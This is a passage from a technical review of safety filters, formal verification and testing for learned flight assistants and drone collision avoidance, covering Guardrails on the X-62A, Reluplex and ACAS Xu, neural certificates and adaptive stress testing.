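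The blending itself causes the oscillation. If the pilot is pushing the aircraft towards the floor with a command of 0.5 g and the backup commands 1.5 g, the blend is 1 g at the height where each has half the authority. This keeps the flight path roughly straight, but the aircraft is still descending at that height, so it sinks further. The backup's share then grows and bends the path upwards, and the aircraft climbs back through that height. The pilot's share then grows, and the cycle starts again.

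Reducing the pilot's share of control more sharply near the limit would lessen the oscillation, as would a stronger backup manoeuvre. The researchers decided against both because they considered it more important for the pilot to keep enough authority near the limit.

Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. The blend depends on a simulated recovery, and a gentle backup loses more height during that recovery. For example, an aircraft descending at 10 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 124 metres if it levels off with an extra half g, but 31 metres with an extra 2 g. A stronger backup could therefore let Guardrails act later and reduce the oscillation, but the pilot would feel it more, and one aim of the altitude test was to avoid abrupt changes.

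In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails didn't control airspeed, and the researchers propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. For a fixed-wing aircraft, losing speed could matter more than a small load-factor overshoot, because an aircraft that gets too slow will stall.

Fourteen passes are encouraging but can't establish a low failure rate. Even if they had been independent repeats of the same trial, they would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 19% at the 95% confidence level. A human pilot gave the commands in every flight, so the flights did not test the filter with a learned agent. The researchers do not report injecting any sensor faults. Singletary has a commercial interest in the results as co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which turns this research into products.

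The team had previously tested the method outdoors on a quadrotor, which stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual wall. The wall's coordinates were fixed and known in advance, but a drone must detect a person before it can avoid them. Stopping from 100 kilometres per hour takes 77 metres at a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, so the drone would have to detect the person from at least that far away to stop in time.

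### Filters over learned controllers

Real flights with a filter over a learned controller are rarer, and the best-documented recent ones had no pilot. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer a quadrotor past obstacles using a depth camera, and corrected the network's commands with a barrier filter. They flew the quadrotor through each of four indoor courses ten times at each of three speeds. Four of the 120 flights failed, three of them at the highest speed, 7 metres per second. The quadrotor also flew more than 35 metres through a forest at an average of 7 metres per second.

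The team doesn't report any real flights without the filter, so its contribution is clear only in simulation:

| Target speed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% |

A quarter of the flights at 7 metres per second failed even with the filter, which Zhang and colleagues describe as enforcing strict collision avoidance. Success meant reaching the goal, so some of these drones may have got stuck without hitting anything. Others may have crashed because the camera missed an obstacle or the motors couldn't brake hard enough. In a separate simulation with many moving obstacles, 64% of flights succeeded, and most failures involved obstacles approaching from a blind spot.

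The Air Force tried something similar on the X-62A in April 2026, when the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous agents within limits set by the user, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The article gives no results for these rules, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere. Researchers had been working towards such a test for years. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) worked out safety requirements for a hypothetical flight in which a neural network would join a formation while a filter kept it inside a geofence and away from the other aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), by two of the Guardrails researchers and their colleagues, simulated a filter on an X-62A that a neural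 network was flying towards another aircraft.

A learned agent can also counteract its safety filter. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, study an agent that compensates for differences between an aircraft's expected and actual motion. If the filter reduces a roll, the agent can treat the reduction as a disturbance and command more roll to cancel it. With a blended filter, part of this extra command would reach the aircraft. They prevent this by including the filter's correction in the expected motion, so the agent no longer treats it as an error. They tested the method only in simulation.

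Filters can be ineffective for other reasons. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated about 65 delivery drones whose learned controllers kept them apart by changing speed. They then added satellite-navigation errors of up to 60 metres, chosen to make nearby drones seem further away. They compared two remedies, both based on the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty data:

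- A barrier filter checked the controller's commands against this worst case. It made almost no difference to the number of near-collisions, defined as drones passing within 100 metres of each other.
- The other remedy gave the worst case to the controller as its input and left its commands alone. Near-collisions fell by 90%, from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation run.

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the barrier filter's short horizon. It looked one second ahead, while the controller had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. The filter also predicted each drone's next position as if the others would hold their speed. These results show that a poorly designed filter can be nearly useless, but they aren't evidence against filters that simulate a complete escape manoeuvre. Correcting the input raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when navigation was accurate.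 In a drone with a human pilot, this correction would make the agent more cautious but do nothing about a dangerous command from the pilot.

### Limits that drift with a faulty assistant

Uzun and Yildiz look at faults in the assistant itself. Their filter limits how far assistance can change the pilot's workload, which they calculate from the pilot's command y and how fast it is changing:

workload = y² + (dy/dt)²

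Too much work overloads the pilot, and too little can make them lose track of the flight. In the researchers' previous design, a faulty assistant could shift the acceptable workload range. Suppose the workload is 50 and the filter allows anything within 10 of the recent workload. A fault raises the workload to 58, which moves the allowed range from 40–60 to 48–68. The fault can then raise the workload to 66, which is within the new range but outside the original one. The limit on MCAS had a similar flaw because it started over with each activation.

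With their remedy, the parallel simulation of the pilot flying unassisted, the range stays at 40–60 as long as the simulated workload stays at 50. The real flight must also stay close to the simulated one:

eᵀWe ≤ η²

Here e is the difference between the two flights, including the pilot's state, and W weights its parts. η sets how large the difference may become.

The researchers tested this on a simulated F-16 following a changing pitch command. A simulated pilot flew alone for ten seconds, then an assistant began adding commands. The table shows how much the tracking error, the gap between commanded and actual pitch, changed compared with the pilot flying alone.

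| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Large error that keeps growing | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

Flying alone, the model pilot had a root-mean-square error of 3.5 degrees. Reversed assistance raised it to 5.7 degrees without the filter and 3.9 with it. Healthy assistance reduced it to 2.5 degrees without the filter and 3.1 with it, so the filter removed more than half of the benefit.

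The filter reduces good assistance because it limits how far the flight may depart from the unassisted one, even when the departure is an improvement. This limit also explains why the amplified assistant did so well with the filter. Its commands were generally in the right direction but far too large, and the filter cut them down to a useful size. A larger η would let through more of the benefit of healthy assistance, but also more of the harm from faulty assistance.

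The filter raises average tracking error by 17.3 percentage points when the assistance is healthy and lowers it by 50.8 points when the assistance is reversed. It therefore reduces average error overall only if the assistance is reversed more than about 25% of the time, and no one would fly with an assistant that unreliable. A better reason to use the filter is that it prevents rare but severe failures, such as the amplified assistance, which made the simulated aircraft unstable.

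The simulation was also unusually favourable to the method. The assistant was a copy of the pilot model, and the parallel simulation used the same model, so its prediction of unassisted flight was exact. Real pilots steer differently when they get tired or when an assistant starts helping. A gust of wind would also move the real aircraft but not the simulated one, and the filter could then reduce healthy assistance because of the difference. If the gust pushed the difference past the permitted limit, even switching the assistance off might not bring it back within the limit straight away, and the proof would no longer apply.

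### Taking control from the pilot or returning it

Guardrails and the filter by Uzun and Yildiz use opposite fallbacks. Guardrails takes control from the pilot and flies a manoeuvre that engineers have analysed, so it fails when that manoeuvre is the source of the danger. Uzun and Yildiz's filter takes authority from the assistant and returns it to the pilot, so it fails when the pilot is the source of the danger.

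| What goes wrong | Fallback to a manoeuvre | Fallback to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot steers towards a crowd | The vehicle turns away or stops | The dangerous command goes through |
| The pilot loses consciousness | The manoeuvre begins near a limit | Nobody is in control |
| The assistant's commands are reversed | No correction until a limit is near | The assistance is reduced early |
| The position reading is wrong | The manoeuvre may be harmful | A pilot who can see the error may still fly safely |

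The filters also protect different things. Guardrails would let a reversed assistant make the aircraft hard to fly as long as the aircraft stayed away from the limits. Uzun and Yildiz's filter has no altitude limit, so it would not stop a pilot from flying into the ground.

A drone could use both filters, with the pilot-based filter restricting the assistant first and a filter like Guardrails then checking the combined command. With a reversed assistant near a crowd, the pilot would regain most of the control but still couldn't fly too close to people. Nobody appears to have tested this combination in flight.

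A false position reading could still make the combination's final filter steer the drone the wrong way. The X-62A carries a safety pilot for such cases, and the pilot ended one Guardrails test by taking over about 40 seconds after the filter began to intervene. A drone pilot watching from a distance would find it harder to notice the error.

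## Proving properties of a neural network before flight

Tests and simulations check individual situations, so there can always be an untested one in which the system fails. Formal verification looks for a mathematical proof that covers every situation in a stated range. The simplest kind of proof has this form:

for every input x in X, the output N(x) is in Y

A proof can show that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a range, such as every position of another aircraft between one and two kilometres away. A more ambitious proof covers the whole flight path as the network steers for many seconds. Both kinds of proof apply to one fixed set of weights, so engineers must redo them after retraining the network.

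### A network small enough to check by hand

This network computes the difference between two inputs, |x1 − x2|:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.2. This is true because the largest possible value of y is 1, when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

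The quickest method tracks only a lower and an upper bound on the value at each point in the network. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every output the network can produce and some that it can't. The sum could reach 2 only if x1 were both larger and smaller than x2. The method doesn't rule this out because it treats the two ReLUs separately.

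An over-approximation can prove that a property holds but can't show that it fails. An upper bound of 1.1 would have proved the property, but a bound of 2 is too loose to determine whether it holds.

The proof splits the inputs into two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second unit outputs zero and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the same argument applies with x1 and x2 swapped. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the maximum of y is 1 and the property holds. If the engineer had asked whether y stays below 0.8, the search would have found a counterexample, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

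Proving a property can take a lot of computation because there are so many cases to check. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Two units have up to four, and 300 have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Often the state of one ReLU determines the states of others, as it did here, which leaves fewer cases to check. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

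Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. If z is x1 − x2, the second unit's input is −z, and so

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

This bound accounts for the connection between the units and gives the exact answer without splitting. In larger networks such bounds are usually not exact, so the best current tools combine them with splitting.

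### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, collision-avoidance logic for drones, is the flight application that verification researchers have studied most. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to select one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second).

The original logic was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for typical certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks, together taking up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate an early version of the table. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs and gives every advisory a score, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected.

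Engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted stronger evidence for the networks, so they wrote Reluplex, a program that searches for an input that violates a given property. If the search covers all the possibilities and finds no such input, the property is proved. The table lists seven of the ten properties they checked. Reluplex proved the other three on one network each.

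| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear" scores below a set threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| In similar conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
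| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | Violated |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing. This was far less than checking all 2³⁰⁰ cases would take, because splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

A counterexample doesn't always mean the network is wrong. The researchers judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real error in which the network's output differed from the original table, and they planned to correct it by retraining.

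### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Proving these ten properties does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other. A network could advise a left turn and, a second later, a right turn. Each could be acceptable by itself, but together they could leave the drone on its original heading. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that no one had yet proved that the aircraft would never collide, whatever their starting positions.

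Closed-loop reachability addresses this by including the motion of the aircraft. It starts with a range of positions and speeds, works out which advisories the network could give anywhere in that range, and calculates where each would take the aircraft. It repeats this from the new range until the encounter ends.

Over-approximation is a bigger problem here because it accumulates. Suppose a drone is between 20 and 22 metres from a wall, and each second a network sets its approach speed to 10 or 5 metres per second. If the tool can't rule out either speed, the distance a second later is 10 to 12 metres or 15 to 17 metres. Merging these into one range gives 10 to 17 metres, which includes distances the drone can't be at. Keeping them separate avoids this, but the number of ranges can double every second and reach 1,024 after ten seconds.

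*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses reachability to verify two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of real collision avoidance systems. HorizontalCAS advises turns, and VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the prototype could allow collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly and flies ideal manoeuvres, and another aircraft that only flies straight. These assumptions make collisions easier to avoid, so the failure is strong evidence against the prototype. Most of the checks on these networks had succeeded in 2017, so correct individual advisories do not guarantee a safe encounter.

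### What the tools could handle in 2026

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for thirteen tools. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. Reluplex, on older hardware, had needed an average of more than two and a half hours for each network on which it proved the first property.

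The winner, α,β-CROWN, a tool from several universities, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code.

| Problem set | Inputs to the network | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 80 of 80 |
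| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Photograph classifier with 138 million parameters | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify | Thousands | 38 of 60 |

The photograph classifier is by far the largest network, but each of its problems covers only small changes to one photograph. A control problem has to cover a wide range of positions and speeds, so a far smaller network can be just as hard to verify. Only two tools solved all 80 quadrotor problems, and the next best solved nine. Even these problems are simplified, because the quadrotor moves only in two dimensions and a small network approximates its equations of motion.

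Camera images raise a different problem, because nobody can write down the range of pixel values that means "a child is standing on the landing pad". In the taxiing problems, a second network avoids this by generating the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The tools check both networks together. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and a real taxiway may look different.

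The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen lost points for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples. The winner lost points once, on problems designed to have hard-to-find counterexamples. Rounding is one source of error, since most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Katz and colleagues had already warned that rounding kept Reluplex from guaranteeing correct answers. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

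### Safety Nets

If a network only has to imitate a table, engineers can compare the two at every entry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this at the German Aerospace Center with HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They build a Safety Net in three steps:

1. They train networks on the whole table. Memorising the data is usually a fault in machine learning, but here it is the aim.
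2. They run the networks on every entry and save each wrong answer, with its correction, in a small lookup table.
3. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest table entry and looks for a correction. If there is none, it uses the network's answer.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the original table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct from the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
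| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 5 MB | 234 MB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 megabytes of memory on a recent flight management computer, and each responds in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. The corrections are essential because the VerticalCAS networks alone give the wrong advisory for about one entry in 45.

The system is guaranteed to agree with the original table at every entry, but not between entries, where nearly all real situations fall. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 1.5 kilometres, this shifts the other aircraft's assumed position by almost 120 metres. The original system interpolates between entries, so it can select a different advisory in the same situation.

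An earlier version by Damour and colleagues did cover the gaps, by dividing the range of situations into 304,000 boxes and using verification tools to check the network throughout each one. But it fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only one value of the time to closest approach.

A Safety Net also reproduces any mistake in the original table. The table's advisories are the best ones according to a mathematical model of how aircraft behave, so they can be wrong for encounters that the model describes badly. HorizontalCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 61 metres per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range of speeds and distances in the ACAS Xu standard would be about 10,000 times larger.

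The method is difficult to apply to an assistant like the Monash landing agent because no table of correct answers exists for it. The right command depends on what the pilot wants, and a table covering even ten inputs with ten values each would need ten billion entries.

### Learned safety certificates

When engineers have no formula for a safety filter's margin, they can train a network to estimate it and then verify that network. A verified network of this kind is called a neural certificate. If V(x) is the learned margin and a value of zero or more is supposed to mean "safe", the verifier has to prove two statements for every state x:

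- If V(x) ≥ 0, the vehicle obeys the hard limit at x.
- If V(x) ≥ 0, then V(f(x)) ≥ 0, where f(x) is the state one step later under the backup manoeuvre.

The second statement is forward invariance, checked one step at a time.

Suppose a network has learned that a drone approaching a person is safe if it is at least one second's travel away. Its safety value is then V = d − v, where d is the distance in metres and v is the speed in metres per second, and it treats the drone as safe when V is at least zero. The verifier can prove that no state the network treats as safe is a collision, because d can't be negative when V is at least zero. But it can't prove that V stays at least zero as the drone brakes. At 12 metres and 12 metres per second, V is zero. After a tenth of a second of braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone is 10.8 metres away and flying at 11.5 metres per second, so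 V is −0.7. The verifier returns the starting state as a counterexample. That state is dangerous because the drone needs 14.4 metres to stop and has only 12. Training then corrects V for such states, and the verifier tries again.

These rounds of proof and retraining can take hours. In October 2026, Clement and colleagues shortened them by searching for whole regions of bad states instead of single states, and training on many examples from each region. Their certificates have only 64 ReLUs and cover systems with two to six state variables, such as a pendulum, a robot arm and a model car. With the new method, the final proofs took about 3 to 70 seconds on average.

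A verified certificate can still exclude many safe states. For a pole balanced on a cart, the certificates covered only 45% of the safe states, and a filter would intervene needlessly in many of the others. For the robot arm, they covered 70%, up from 49% with the previous training method.

Clement and colleagues also tested a certificate on the model car. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time, the backup controller alone crashed four times and the filtered controller never crashed. The filter overrode the ordinary controller 58% of the time on average. The car also braked whenever it was predicted to leave the certified set. This braking may have prevented some of the crashes, and the proof doesn't cover it. The same certificate then worked on a real one-tenth-scale car on a track it had not driven before.

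### Checking a certificate during operation

Verifying a certificate for every possible state wastes computation if the vehicle visits only a few of them. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose checking only the region that the vehicle could reach soon. They point out that covering a single path through a six-variable grid takes about 100 points, compared with a trillion for the whole grid.

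If the monitor observes the vehicle every ε seconds and the emergency response needs h seconds, each check has to look ahead 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds for a warning to arrive early enough. The extra 2ε covers the calculation and the wait for the next result. For example, a drone observed every 0.1 seconds that needs 2 seconds to stop would have to check the next 2.2 seconds of flight in less than 0.1 seconds.

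The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, which is useful when the controller is a human. But the region it checks must then contain everywhere the pilot could take the vehicle. A drone that can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared in any direction can be up to 12 metres from its expected position after 2.2 seconds. In a narrow street, that region would include the walls and any pedestrians, so the monitor would raise an alarm on almost every flight. Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on a simulated satellite approaching another spacecraft, where there is much more room.

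### The pilot in the proof

Shared control makes verification harder because the vehicle's next state depends partly on the pilot. A proof has to either cover every command the pilot could give or assume something about how pilots behave.

Allowing every command gives the strongest guarantee, but many arbitration rules can't meet it. Under the Monash averaging rule, if the pilot requests 1.2 metres per second towards a bystander and the agent requests a, the drone's commanded velocity is

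(1.2 + a)/2

This is zero or less only if the agent requests its full 1.2 metres per second in the opposite direction. A verifier could check whether the network always does so near people, but a trained network will rarely be that exact. If the pilot could request 1.5 metres per second, no agent could keep the drone from moving closer.

A limit that holds for every pilot therefore needs a filter that can override the pilot completely, like the one Clement and colleagues tested on the model car. This gives the pilot less freedom, because the filter may brake when the pilot was about to swerve safely around someone.

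A proof can avoid relying on a filter that overrides the pilot's commands by assuming how the pilot will behave. Suppose a person comes into view 25 metres ahead of a drone flying at 10 metres per second, and the proof assumes that the pilot brakes fully within one second. The drone travels 10 metres before braking and 10 metres while stopping, so it stops 5 metres short of the person without the filter intervening. If the pilot takes 1.6 seconds to brake, the drone needs 26 metres to stop and hits the person. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this pilot because its assumption is false.

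The agent can also make the assumption false by changing how the pilot behaves. For example, an engineer might measure pilots flying alone and prove stability for every gain up to 0.6. If an agent then resists those pilots and they push three times as hard, as in the earlier hovering example, the proof no longer covers them.

A surrogate pilot trained on recordings of people flying with the agent would capture some of this change. The 2026 competition introduced a problem format that can describe several networks at once, so an engineer could in principle verify an agent and a surrogate pilot together. The size of the combined problem would be a serious obstacle. A five-second landing with five commands per second would run each network 25 times, so if each network had 300 ReLUs, the combined problem would have 15,000. The proof would also apply only to that surrogate.

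*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) proves that, under an assumed model of how the aircraft move, an aircraft that follows a collision-avoidance network has less than a 6.05% chance of a near-collision. An engineer could include the pilot in such a model, for example by assuming that 95% of pilots react within a second. This would account for slow pilots without assuming that every pilot reacts as badly as possible. But the bound would depend on the 95% figure being accurate, and rare, dangerous reactions are the hardest to measure.

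Even systems that only advise pilots depend on these assumptions. Under the operating plan for the Safety Nets, pilots first judge whether they can safely follow an advisory. Bak and Tran's analysis allowed no time for this decision. Two aircraft approaching head-on at HorizontalCAS's assumed speed get 122 metres closer every second, or about 610 metres closer if a pilot takes five seconds to decide.

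Some properties can't be proved if the pilot can give any command. A minimum distance from people can be defined in terms of the vehicle's state, but "the drone lands where the pilot wants" also depends on the pilot's intention, which no sensor measures. Two pilots can give identical commands while aiming for different pads, so the same landing would be wrong for at least one of them.

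## Testing with simulated pilots, volunteers and real aircraft

Engineers have to test whether an assistant will land a drone where the pilot wants, because nobody can prove that it will. They usually begin in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and end with real flights under fewer and fewer restrictions. A simulator can run millions of flights, far more than engineers can fly for real, but only real flights include the conditions that the simulator's programmers didn't think of.

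### Simulation with surrogate pilots

Developers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have the most experience with this stage. Their systems only advise pilots, but the developers still have to simulate people. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes their encounter models, which are statistical models of how aircraft behave when they are close together. One set of models came from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. A model has to preserve the relationships between variables. For example, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, and a model without this relationship would generate encounters that rarely happen in reality.

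The equivalent for a drone assistant would be a model of wind, obstacles, sensor errors and pilots. Engineers could run every new version of the agent through the same million simulated landings, which would quickly expose large errors and anything that retraining had made worse. These tests would miss problems that the simulator doesn't model. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the combat agents that later flew on the X-62A consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but those simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added one before the live flights.

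A badly chosen test can also give misleading results. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many tests of self-driving cars create situations that no car could handle, so a failure is not evidence of a flaw in the software. Other tests are too easy. If a car can pass a green light without changing speed, the test can't distinguish careful from reckless driving. Similarly, a landing by a surrogate pilot who makes no mistakes can't show whether the agent can rescue a pilot, although it can show whether the agent interferes needlessly.

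### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures. Suppose a drone crashes only when a severe gust coincides with a slow reaction by the pilot. If severe gusts occur in one landing in 10,000 and slow reactions occur independently in one in 100, the crash rate is one in a million. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 crashes, or 100 million simulated landings.

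Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions common and then corrects for having done so. An engineer could put the gust in half of the landings and the slow reaction in half. A quarter of the landings would then crash, and each crash would count as only a small fraction of one:

(0.0001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.000004

If dangerous conditions are made more common in the simulation, 1,000 landings would produce about 250 crashes. Weighted by how rare those conditions really are, these count as 0.001 of a crash, or one crash in a million landings. It is hard to know which conditions to make common. The cross-entropy method chooses them over several rounds, each time favouring conditions that produced failures or near-failures in the previous round. The estimate also depends on the probabilities assumed for real flights. If it treats severe gusts and slow reactions as independent, but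 gusts actually make pilots ten times more likely to react slowly, the real crash rate is ten times higher than the estimate.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make the system fail. A reinforcement-learning program plays against the system under test, choosing the disturbances at each step, such as a gust or a turn by another aircraft. Its total reward is

bonus if the system fails − closest distance if it doesn't + sum of log p(disturbance)

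The distance term guides the search towards near misses. The last term favours likely disturbances, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose that at each of three steps a moderate gust has a probability of 0.2, a strong gust 0.001 and calm air 0.799. If the drone would crash after either three moderate gusts or one strong gust followed by two steps of calm air, the search should return the moderate gusts, because their probability of 0.2³ = 0.008 is more than twelve times that of the other sequence.

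*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision avoidance system that airliners carry. The researchers searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state the researchers couldn't see, so the search controlled only the simulator's random numbers. The same search could therefore test a neural network.

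| What the search looked for | Starting situations | Situations where it found one |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision with ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| Near-collision with ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| Near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS | 2,700 | 10 |
| Near-collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X | 2,700 | 22 |

A search designed to make ACAS X fail found 18 cases in which it did. Because the search targeted failures, this doesn't mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. Ordinary random simulation found none when given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters. In random simulations of about six million encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision in roughly one in 5,700, about 20% fewer than TCAS.

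The search found failures that engineers could act on. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the aircraft received the same instruction and approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers were already working on this rare fault. In one TCAS case, two aircraft crossed in altitude while the pilots were still reacting, so following the advice brought them closer together. TCAS then reversed its advice, and the same thing happened again. This is the same delayed-correction problem that makes a pilot and an assistant oscillate, although these pilots were simulated.

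The simulated pilots always obeyed, exactly five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one, and their sensors had no errors. The search therefore could not find accidents that depended on a pilot ignoring the advice or on a faulty sensor reading.

The method of comparing two systems would be especially useful for assistants. An engineer could simulate the same surrogate pilot with and without the agent and find the accidents the agent causes by searching for flights that fail only with it. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a learned flight assistant. Engineers still use adaptive stress testing in other fields, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. For small drones, *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) presents SaFUZZ, which tests the kind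 of transition that occurs in a handover between agent and pilot. The tool automatically varies its tests to find faults in mode changes, failsafes and interactions with people.

### Simulator trials with people

Simulated pilots become careless, fight the controls or misread a green light only if someone programs them to. Trials with people can reveal these reactions before anyone is at risk, but they usually miss rare failures. If an agent causes a crash in one landing in 1,000, a trial of 280 assisted landings, the size of the 2022 Monash study, has about a 24% chance of including one. People may also fly less carefully when a crash only resets the simulation.

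Some of pilots' reactions are easier to measure in flight. DARPA, the US military's research agency, studied whether pilots trusted an AI to dogfight while they managed the wider battle. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), test pilots took part in simulator trials and also flew L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses.

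Most trials of learned assistants report how often people succeed and crash. These figures can hide harm done by the agent. Suppose that 1,000 simulated flights, each repeated with the same surrogate pilot and the same wind, give these results:

| | Safe without the agent | Crash without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with the agent | 880 | 80 |
| Crash with the agent | 20 | 20 |

The agent cuts crashes from 100 to 40, but it causes 20 of those 40. Another agent might also leave 40 crashes by preventing 60 and causing none. The risk ratio, the standard safety measure in collision avoidance, is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it. Both agents have a risk ratio of 0.4, but a pilot who flies well would have good reason to prefer the second.

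An assistance trial should therefore measure several things besides success:

- **Harmful interventions.** These are cases where the agent turned a safe flight into an unsafe one, or took the vehicle somewhere the pilot didn't want to go. A person can't repeat a flight identically, so the researchers have to replay the pilot's commands in a simulator without the agent. This is only an estimate, because the pilot would have steered differently.
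- **Missed interventions.** Researchers should count the pilot errors that the agent could have corrected but didn't. A cautious agent can score well on harmful interventions simply by doing nothing.
- **Time to regain control.** The clock should start when the pilot first opposes the agent or presses the disengage button, and stop when the vehicle follows the pilot. The slowest cases matter more than the average.
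- **Results for the worst pilots.** If 20 people make ten landings each and 95% succeed, the ten failures could be spread among ten people or could all belong to one person whom the agent consistently misunderstands.
- **Behaviour when the agent fails.** The researchers should freeze, delay and reverse the agent's output without warning, in separate flights, and compare the results with flying alone.

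Collision avoidance developers also count unnecessary alerts and reversals of advice, because both make pilots stop trusting the system. The equivalent counts for an assistant would be interventions in flights that were going well and reversals of its own corrections.

### Flights with a safety pilot

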